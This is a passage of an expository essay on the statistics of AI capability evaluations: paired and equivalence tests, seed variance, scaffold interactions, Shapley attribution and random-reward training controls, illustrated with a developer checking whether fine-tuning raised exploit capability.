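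The tasks also have to be independent. One reading test in Miller's paper has 9,622 questions, but they come in 588 groups, each based on one passage. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Results on exploit tasks that involve the same piece of software are probably correlated in a similar way.

Giving both models the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because an unusually easy batch raises both scores and the comparison depends only on tasks that one model solves and the other does not. In the formula, the share of such tasks replaces 2p(1 − p). Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found that pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of about four. The two models typically disagreed on 12% of tasks. (Singh's task counts allow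 for failure at only one end, so they give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, but this does not affect the reduction from pairing.) The table applies the 12% figure to the developer's case, although a fine-tuned model may well disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed model disagrees with its original.

| Margin | Design | Equivalence test | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
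| 5 points | Separate tasks | 1,285 | 930 |
| 5 points | Same tasks, 12% disagreement | 410 | 300 |
| 2 points | Separate tasks | 8,030 | 5,800 |
| 2 points | Same tasks, 12% disagreement | 2,570 | 1,860 |

A paired comparison can also overturn the developer's original result. Suppose both models had attempted the same 200 tasks, and the new model solved 18 that the predecessor failed but failed 6 that the predecessor solved. The scores are still 30% and 24%, but the 95% interval now runs from about +1 to +11 points, so the gain is statistically significant. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of an unpaired comparison when both models took the same test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a paired test to detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

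Pairing requires records of which model solved which task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results on 5,000 problems for each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it had to base its claim of equivalence on the averages of three runs.

### Repeated attempts and training runs

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found that scores varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The smallest test had 30 problems, so solving one more raised the score by more than three points.

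Averaging several attempts at each task reduces this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that with one attempt and no pairing, two models had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. Extra attempts eventually stop helping because they don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

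Training itself is a further source of variation. Two runs with the same data and settings produce different models if they have different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. If the developer trains one model with the intervention and one without, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

*2 × V(run) + V(task)/n + V(attempt)/(nK)*

for n tasks with K attempts at each. More tasks shrink the second and third terms but leave the first as it was. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. In the formulas that Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, collected, treating more patients at each clinic does not reduce the part of the variance that comes from differences between clinics. Only more clinics do, or in the developer's case more training runs.

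The variation between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports three training runs of a model for reasoning in Greek that differed only in the seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe measured during the previous weeks of work on the training data. Part of the spread probably did not reflect skill, because the worst run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

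The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. If the invented developer's runs vary as much, a one-sided test with a 5-point margin needs about 10 runs with the fine-tuning and 10 without, and an equivalence test needs about 14 of each, however many tasks each run is tested on. With only one run of each, the upper limit on the effect would be about 10 points above the observed difference. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, which differs a lot between training methods. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports variation of only 0.3 points across three runs of its method, so developers need to measure the variation in their own training.

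A standard deviation can also be a poor summary of how results vary between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and found that, depending on the seed, their scores on longer sums fell into a high group or a low group. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. The skill appeared suddenly and at different times.

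Suppose a capability appears in 50% of runs without an intervention and in 90% with it. A single pair of runs will still match half the time, with either both models or neither having the capability. Starting both runs from the same base model removes random variation from pretraining but not from fine-tuning.

Hardly anyone can afford ten full-scale runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved copies of a model from a single run. This gives some idea of the noise, but those copies share nearly all of their training, so they cannot reveal a capability that would have appeared only with another seed.

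Turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts can make results more sensitive to noise in the testing. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained 30 small agents with memory to perform tasks in a grid world. Testing noise accounted for 16% of the differences between their final scores, but 76% of the differences in the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Repeating the tests on the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30.

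### Tests that are too hard, too easy or too many

If 180 of the 200 tasks are too hard for either model, a gain of 50 points on the other 20 raises the overall score by only 5 points. This is a floor effect. A ceiling effect similarly hides differences when both models solve nearly every task. Both make it easier to conclude that the intervention had no effect. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which the two models are unlikely to differ, because those tasks take resources to run without helping to detect a change. But removing the 180 tasks turns a 5-point gain into a 50-point gain, so the developer has to choose a margin that suits the remaining tasks.

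The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable when the success rate is near zero. It gives a model with no successes a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certainly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited conventional ones. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, an exact calculation shows that a model that fails all 41 ExploitBench tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 7%.

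Developers also test many capabilities at once. If a developer claims that none of 20 capabilities rose by 5 points or more, and requires all 20 tests to pass, the error rate for the whole claim stays at 5% without any correction. But this requirement reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time, even if the fine-tuning did nothing. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,320 tasks per capability in the one-sided, unpaired case, compared with 930 for an 80% chance of passing a single test.

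Publishing only the passes creates a different problem, because if all 20 capabilities had risen by exactly 5 points, about one of them would still pass by luck. Correcting for the number of tests, as *NOLLI* does, guards against this. Averaging all the capabilities into one score is easier, but it reduces a 40-point gain in one of them to a two-point gain in the average.

### A small average can hide a large effect

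Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single test. Singh describes two compressed versions of a model that scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. On 9.1% of the problems, only the first version was right, and on 8.5%, only the second was. Singh's larger collection includes 145 comparisons with identical overall scores, and in 128 of them the models solved different sets of tasks. Some of this is luck, since Kübler and colleagues found that answers often flip even when the model is unchanged. Repeated attempts at each task would help separate real changes from luck.

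An auditor may want to know how many of the new model's successes depended on the fine-tuning. The probability of necessity is the chance that a success would have been a failure without the intervention. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far two success rates can narrow it down when there is no confounding:

*lowest value = (0.30 − 0.24)/0.30 = 20%*

*highest value = min(0.30, 1 − 0.24)/0.30 = 100%.*

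The share of the new model's successes that its predecessor would have failed is lowest, at 20%, if the new model solves everything the predecessor could solve and a few more tasks. This requires that fine-tuning never turns a success into a failure, which is a strong assumption about training. The share is highest, at 100%, if the two models solve entirely different tasks. If both models scored 30%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so even a perfect result on an equivalence test would not determine it.

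Splitting the tasks by type or difficulty can narrow the range for the share of successes that depended on the fine-tuning, as *Stratified Analysis of ‘Probabilities of Causation’* (2012) shows. Suppose 50 of the 200 tasks are easy, and the predecessor solved 45 of them and the new model 47. On the 150 hard tasks, the predecessor solved 3 and the new model 13. The predecessor failed only 5 easy tasks, so at most 5 of the new model's easy successes depended on the fine-tuning. Even if all 13 of its hard successes did too, the total would be 18 out of 60, or 30%. The overall range therefore shrinks from 20–100% to 20–30%. But at least 10 of the 13 hard successes depended on the fine-tuning, and a safety team probably cares most about the hard tasks.

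### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

All these calculations assume that the fine-tuning is the only relevant difference between the models. A sensitivity analysis works out how far this assumption can fail before the conclusion changes. When a developer claims no effect, the confounders to worry about are those that lower the score of the fine-tuned models, for example because the developer fine-tuned mostly weaker base models. If a weakness costs g points, and a share q₁ of the fine-tuned models and q₀ of the others have it, then

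*hidden gain = g × (q₁ − q₀).*

A weakness that lowers a model's score by 10 points can hide a 5-point gain if 70% of the fine-tuned models have it and only 20% of the others do. To hide that gain on its own, a weakness must lower scores by at least 5 points. If the developer compares only two models, each share is either 0% or 100%, so anything that lowers only the fine-tuned model's score by 5 points can hide the gain.

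Tian and Pearl give a correction for the probability of necessity, assuming that the intervention never turns a success into a failure. Suppose the developer fine-tuned half of the models and both halves score 24%, but the fine-tuned half would have scored only 19% without it. Without any fine-tuning, all the models together would have averaged 21.5%, and successes by fine-tuned models make up 12% of all attempts. The corrected value is

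*(0.24 − 0.24)/0.24 + (0.24 − 0.215)/0.12 ≈ 21%.*

About a fifth of the fine-tuned models' successes depended on the fine-tuning, although the scores show no difference at all.

Even when a claim passes its test, a small unrecorded difference in how the models were tested may be enough to overturn it. Suppose a new model and its comparison model each attempt 1,285 tasks and both score exactly 25%. The 90% interval for the new model's gain has an upper end of +2.8 points, which is below the 5-point margin. But if an unrecorded difference lowered the new model's score by more than 2.2 points, the corrected interval would cross the margin and the claim would fail. Differences in test set-up can easily be that large. In a small experiment with one model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from the model's text, and its score on a mathematics test went from 23.2% to 56.6%. More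 tasks would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited tasks, a hidden handicap of 5 points would make the claim fail.

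## Testing the model with and without the change

In a comparison run, the developer tests the same model with and without the intervention, keeping the tasks, budget and grader the same. Any difference in scores beyond chance is the effect of the intervention under those conditions. It is better to rule out other differences when designing the test, because an unnoticed one that lowers a fine-tuned model's score by 5 points can make the fine-tuning look harmless.

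### What has to stay the same

A new scaffold is easy to test this way because it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer can remove it and run the tests again, usually with an ordinary scaffold in its place, because a model with no tools cannot run an exploit. The size of the effect then depends on which ordinary scaffold the developer uses.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) compared scaffolds on the same medical tasks, with the same model checkpoint, inference software, context window, time limit and random seeds. It treated prompts, tool formats and the rules for retrying and stopping as part of each scaffold. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that the result is the effect of the whole scaffold and not of any one part.

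Researchers also need to check that the model stays the same with and without the change. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

"The same budget" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal time or equal spending. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on hard command-line tasks with the same time limit in every scaffold. The model scored 60% at $4.66 per task in a scaffold called PI, and 52% at $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness. An equal spending limit would probably have widened the gap in scores.

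### Removing a training change

A developer cannot switch off fine-tuning in a finished model. If fine-tuning was the last step of training, the developer can compare the finished model with the copy saved just before fine-tuning. If other steps followed, the developer has to repeat them on that copy or settle for a method that takes less compute, and each of these options depends on an assumption.

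| What the developer tests against the finished model, or in its place | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|
| The copy saved just before the fine-tuning | No later training step contributed to the gain |
| A second full run without the fine-tuning | Luck in training is small compared with the margin |
| A pair of small models, one with the fine-tuning and one without | Large models respond as small ones do |
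| The full-size model with only part of the fine-tuning | The effect grows steadily with the amount of training |

The assumptions about small models and partial training are risky for skills that appear suddenly. If a small model fails every exploit task with and without the fine-tuning, that is a floor effect, and we can infer little from it about a model ten times the size. A model trained without the fine-tuning also gets less training overall, so a difference might come from the amount of training rather than the fine-tuning in particular. Replacing the fine-tuning with an equal amount of control training addresses this problem.

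In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with 8 billion parameters from the same saved copy, using the same 5,543 recorded attempts at programming tasks. The versions differed only in whether each attempt was judged against others in the same scaffold or against attempts in all four scaffolds. They then tested both versions, and the copy they started from, on 500 new tasks in each scaffold.

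The training added an estimated 0.48 points in one version and 0.77 in the other, and the 99% interval for the larger gain ran from −0.21 to +1.75. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, since the models solved an average of 2.1% of the tasks in the worst scaffold and 9.3% in the best. Testing the trained model and its predecessor in different scaffolds by mistake could have produced a difference much larger than the effect of the training.

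In a fifth scaffold, not used in training, the difference between the two versions was positive for some training seeds and negative for others. It averaged +0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.72. Le and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the two versions are equivalent. That seems right, because the models solved only about 6% of the tasks in the other four scaffolds, so a difference of half a point may not be trivial.

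### When the effect depends on another change

Suppose the invented developer both fine-tunes the model and gives it a new scaffold. A factorial design tests every combination of the two changes. The table shows two possible sets of results. In the first, the changes are complementary, so each does little without the other. In the second, they are redundant, so either one alone produces as much gain as both together.

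| Exploit tasks solved | Complementary changes | Redundant changes |
|---|---|---|
| With neither change | 10% | 10% |
| With the fine-tuning alone | 11% | 30% |
| With the scaffold alone | 12% | 30% |
| With both | 35% | 31% |

The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

*interaction = both − fine-tuning alone − scaffold alone + neither*

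*complementary: 35 − 11 − 12 + 10 = +22 points*

*redundant: 31 − 30 − 30 + 10 = −19 points.*

If the changes are complementary, testing without the new scaffold is misleading. The fine-tuning then appears to add one point, well within a 5-point margin, but it adds 23 points in the scaffold people use. This could happen if the fine-tuning taught the model to plan long attacks and only the new scaffold gave it enough time and memory to carry them out. A larger test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the one-point effect more precisely.

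If the changes are redundant, removing one at a time is misleading, as it was with the ordinary code and the security puzzles. Together the two changes raised the score by 21 points to 31%, but removing either one alone lowers it only to 30%. Perhaps the fine-tuning taught the model to keep trying after a failure, and the scaffold includes an instruction to do the same. Withdrawing the scaffold as a safety measure would then barely reduce the model's capability.

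The developer needs all four scores, because testing only in the best available scaffold would catch the complementary case but miss the redundant one. When one of the changes is a scaffold, this requires only two trained models, each tested with and without the scaffold. Measuring the interaction takes about twice as many tasks per condition as measuring a single difference with the same precision. The number of changes is a bigger obstacle. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, and each combination of training changes needs its own training run, so in practice developers have to guess which changes are likely to interact.

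*Polar* (2026) reports a real case much like the redundant example. It describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, in several coding scaffolds. In Codex, a scaffold from OpenAI, the training raised the share of programming tasks solved from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Qwen Code, a scaffold from the model's own developer, the share rose from 34.6% to 35.2%. Compared with the untrained model in Codex, training alone added about 23 points, switching to Qwen Code alone added about 31, and doing both also added about 31. According to *Polar*, the model probably did not know Codex's tools and learned to use them through the training.

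Training had almost no effect in Qwen Code but produced a sevenfold improvement in Codex, so an auditor who used only one scaffold would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Each trained model took the test only in the scaffold it had trained in, so this was not a strict factorial design. Without a test of the Codex-trained model in Qwen Code, it is unclear whether that model had learned anything beyond how to use Codex.

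### How much scaffolds change scores

Interactions of this sort seem to be common. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require work such as browsing the web and reading files, with three attempts at each question. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model fills three separate roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

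On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. This figure excludes the many Opus runs in the two planning scaffolds that a software fault interrupted. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the largest gap to 14 points. That probably understates how well the planning scaffolds perform, but excluding the runs may overstate it, because the fault arose when the model fetched web pages and may have affected some kinds of question more than others.

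ReAct also had a different web browsing tool and no text editor, so the comparison mixes the effects of planning and tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount. The tools might therefore account for much of the gap.

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty runs left out, this held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. GPT-5.5, from another developer, had a gap of only 6 points. A developer therefore can't measure what a scaffold adds to one model and subtract that amount from another model's score.

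The scaffold can even change which model scores higher. Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and test. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could easily be due to chance, but the 38-point swing, from 8 points ahead in OpenHands to 30 points behind in PI, is about three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

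Part of the reason may be that PI sets no default time limit on commands. Across two of the tests, 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands. Fine-tuning that only taught a model to set time limits could look like a large gain in PI and no gain in a scaffold that sets them automatically.

Other comparisons find large differences, though some rest on little data. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 to 48 points between two scaffolds running the same model on a small set of programming tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, a difference of only four tasks out of the 15 in each condition. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves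 without raising its total score, and recommends testing each model in several scaffolds.

### When an average passes the test

Gringras went further than most by setting a 2-point equivalence margin in advance. The study covers safety behaviour, not capability. It tested six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions to please them). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct, one with a critic that reviews the answer, and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. The analysis covers 60,112 answers.

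ReAct and the critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but within the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which was outside the margin.

Results varied a lot within the two passes. The critic raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points and lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 each, all well outside the margin. When Gringras looked at each scaffold on each of the four tests separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer who claims that a change had no effect on one model needs an interval for that model, because an average over six models can pass when most of them would fail.

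Map-reduce also usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the copies working on the parts treated it as an open question. In a separate experiment, changing the format alone moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different graders. Much of the 7.3-point fall may therefore come from the change in format. The task files were identical in every condition, so an auditor has to read the text that reaches the model to find a problem like this.

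### When the scaffold does the work

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly weak model. The 3,900 test questions were about what characters in stories know, believe and want. GPT-5.4-mini got 49% right with no scaffold. Across 57 scaffolds, most of them by stronger models, it averaged 76%, and the best reached 91%. The models writing the scaffolds had access to only a 5% sample of the questions.

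GPT-5.4-mini could also write scaffolds for itself, and these added 17 to 22 points. That part of the gain looks like a capability the model already had, although many of the scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code and never called the model. In one run, code and fixed rules produced nearly every answer, and the score was 88%.

Testing a fine-tuning run in that scaffold would be pointless. The model does almost nothing there, so the score would stay at 88% whatever the fine-tuning had taught it. Researchers would find the problem by counting how many answers come from the model, or by putting a much weaker model in the same scaffold and seeing whether the score falls.

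Scaffolds also narrowed the difference between models. In matched comparisons, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 27 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold and 12 points higher with one. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds made the stronger model worse in 9 of 20 cases, mostly on tests where it was already doing well.

### The kernel task

In the kernel task, the low-level code problem from the Mythos Preview system card, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The weights were the same with both scaffolds, so training cannot explain the difference. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that the model had some unused capability and was limited by its tools.

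These are best results, not averages, and Anthropic ran each of its tests 30 times. Reporting the best attempt makes sense for a dangerous skill, but that result depends on luck and the number of attempts. With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's best result was 252, higher than its successor's 190.

Claude Mythos Preview's score jumped to 399 in the standard scaffold, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already beaten that figure with a better scaffold. The jump shows that Mythos Preview needs less help to reach that score, which may well matter in practice. It does not show that training enabled Mythos Preview to do anything on this task that Opus 4.6 could not.

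A result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold would help to settle this, but Anthropic's table does not include one. If the scaffold multiplied Mythos Preview's speedup by the same factor as it did for Opus 4.6, the speedup would be about 900, and the new model would be far more capable. If Mythos Preview had learned to do for itself what the scaffold did for Opus 4.6, the speedup would stay close to 400.

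### Dividing up a joint gain

In the complementary example, the two changes together raised the score by 25 points. One way to work out how many of those points to credit to the fine-tuning is to use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Researchers add the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each change with the average number of points it adds.

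If the fine-tuning comes first, it adds 1 point and the scaffold then adds 24. If the scaffold comes first, it adds 2 points and the fine-tuning then adds 23. The shares are

*fine-tuning: (1 + 23)/2 = 12 points*

*scaffold: (2 + 24)/2 = 13 points.*

In the redundant example, each change adds 20 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so each gets 10.5 of the 21 points.

The shares always add up to the whole gain, which makes them attractive for reports, but they are averages over situations that may be very different. If the fine-tuning had added 12 points and the scaffold 13, whether or not the other was present, the shares would be the same as in the complementary example. But removing the scaffold would leave the score at 22%, instead of the 11% in that example, and this difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether restricting the scaffold is enough.

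A change that makes no difference in any combination always gets a share of zero, but a change that does make a difference can also get zero. Suppose the model solves 10% of the tasks with neither change, 5% with the fine-tuning alone, 20% with the scaffold alone and 25% with both. The fine-tuning lowers the score by 5 points without the scaffold and raises it by 5 points with the scaffold, so its share is (−5 + 5)/2 = 0, even though it makes the model better at exploits in the scaffold that people use.

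The shares also depend on how finely the developer divides the changes. If a 24-point gain requires both the fine-tuning and the scaffold, each gets 12 points. If the developer instead lists the scaffold's tools and its memory as separate changes, and the gain requires all three, each gets 8. The fine-tuning's share falls by a third, although the whole gain would still disappear without it.

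## Training on random rewards as a control

Training on random rewards is a negative control. It removes only the ingredient thought to cause the gain and keeps the rest of the training procedure. A placebo does the same in a drug trial. If patients recover just as well on the placebo, they did not need the drug to recover.

In 2025, researchers trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned at random, instead of using a program that rewarded only correct answers. One model still made most of the same improvement, which suggests that most of its gain did not come from finding out which answers were right.

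### The coin-toss experiment

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. They used a common algorithm called GRPO, which works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

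The control changed only step 2. Each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards and tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
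| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The gain from normal training therefore splits into two parts:

*29.1 = 21.4 (training with random rewards) + 7.7 (making the rewards correct).*

Random rewards also produced large gains when the chance of reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%. A chance of zero had no effect, because when all answers get the same reward, the algorithm doesn't reinforce any answer over the others.

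Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse, although OLMo2 did improve with correct ones. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so the small differences may be noise.

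### A useful habit and a low starting score

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 96% of its answers.

The model might have been using code on the easier problems. To check, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only models that are good at it.

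Code cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer that used Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but rewards for wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores. Training can also easily strengthen a model's habit of avoiding repetition.

A paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%, only two points below its score after training on random rewards. Not every random text had this effect, but the result suggests that 49.4% was a poor measure of what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected to the comparison on similar grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the standard chat format lowers the model's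 score and that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to that format.

So a large part of the gain was probably elicitation. That still leaves the question of why coin tosses would bring out anything.

### Clipping

Random rewards should have no effect on average. An answer is as likely to get an above-average reward as a below-average one, so the resulting updates to the model should cancel out over many answers.

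Shao and colleagues suggest that the updates from random rewards don't quite cancel because of clipping, a limit in GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability in one direction once it has changed by about 20% in an update. A token with a probability of 85% can never hit the upper limit, because that would be 102%, while a token with a probability of 2% hits it at 2.4%. Common tokens can therefore become more likely with less restriction than rare ones, and the model does more of whatever it already did often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that was writing code. A fine-tuned OLMo2 model also wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, so reinforcing the habit would not improve its accuracy.

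When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared. But two of their three ways of turning it off also cut training updates by a factor of eight. With the third, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. They copied most of the settings but used different training software and a different prompt. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That calculation doesn't rule out an important effect from clipping, because a small push that always goes the same way can outweigh a large one that keeps changing direction. The gains without clipping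 are better evidence, because they show that a model can improve on random rewards without it, though clipping may have helped in the original experiment.

### Memorised test problems

Random rewards may have strengthened the model's habit of recalling memorized answers. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Much of the test was almost certainly in its pretraining data.

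The model completed 20% of the problems on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025 or a newer version of another test, LiveMathBench. This fits the gains from random rewards, which were large on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 but mostly vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the inner workings of such models, also starts from the hypothesis that these rewards activate stored answers.

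Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, with five or ten steps each. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the original result.

The clean test also differs from MATH-500 in content and scoring. It consists of long calculations, and the correct rewards depended on how close an answer was to the right one, because exactly right answers were too rare. The habits that help the model on MATH-500 may not help much with that kind of arithmetic, even if they don't depend on memory.

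Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide a better test of whether contamination is necessary for these gains. They used newly generated school-style arithmetic problems to train saved copies of OLMo-2, whose model family had gained little before. One copy, saved partway through training, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Memorised answers can't explain that gain, though they could still explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, where the evidence of contamination is overwhelming.

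### How strong the model already was

Chen and colleagues think random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. They trained a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains.

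This shows that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. Contamination may still have mattered, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both the original Llama and its stronger teacher model.

Their theory is also less convincing than their experiments. Suppose the model gets *c* of *G* answers to a problem right. With correct rewards, the total push towards the right answers, before GRPO rescales it, is *c(G − c)/G*. Random rewards lose some of that push, and Chen and colleagues calculate the average loss:

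*average loss = c(G − c)/G.*

Random rewards remove the whole push towards right answers on average, however strong the model is. With 16 answers, the lost push is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a stronger model loses less. The smaller loss may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea more directly with two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. They had each copy write a set of answers, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both copies on both sets. The table shows the average gain over 16 runs.

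| Answers written by | Gain of the earlier copy | Gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Within each row, both copies learned from the same answers with the same rewards, so luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain why the later copy learned better from them. Better answers also helped, which partly fits the strength explanation. Mao and colleagues call a model's potential to improve under a given kind of training its reachability, but they don't explain how random rewards produce the improvement.

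### What correct rewards contributed

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and judged the dispute over clipping, contamination and strength unresolved, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings. That seems fair. The explanations are also compatible, since Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain how random rewards could bring back memorised answers.

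Even without knowing the mechanism, we can conclude from the control that correct rewards were unnecessary for about three quarters of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500. Learning from correct answers therefore doesn't account for the whole gain.

Training on random rewards did change how the model responded to problems, and its score rose by 21.4 points. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* says such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability. Whether reinforcement learning can create new capabilities at all is a separate dispute.

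The result also doesn't prove that correct rewards contributed only 7.7 points in the normal run. When two causes can each produce the same gain, one can make up for the absence of the other, as with the ordinary code and security puzzles in the invented case. The model wrote more and more code with random rewards, whereas with correct rewards it first wrote more code and then less, as its plain-language answers improved. The two runs may therefore have reached similar scores partly in different ways.

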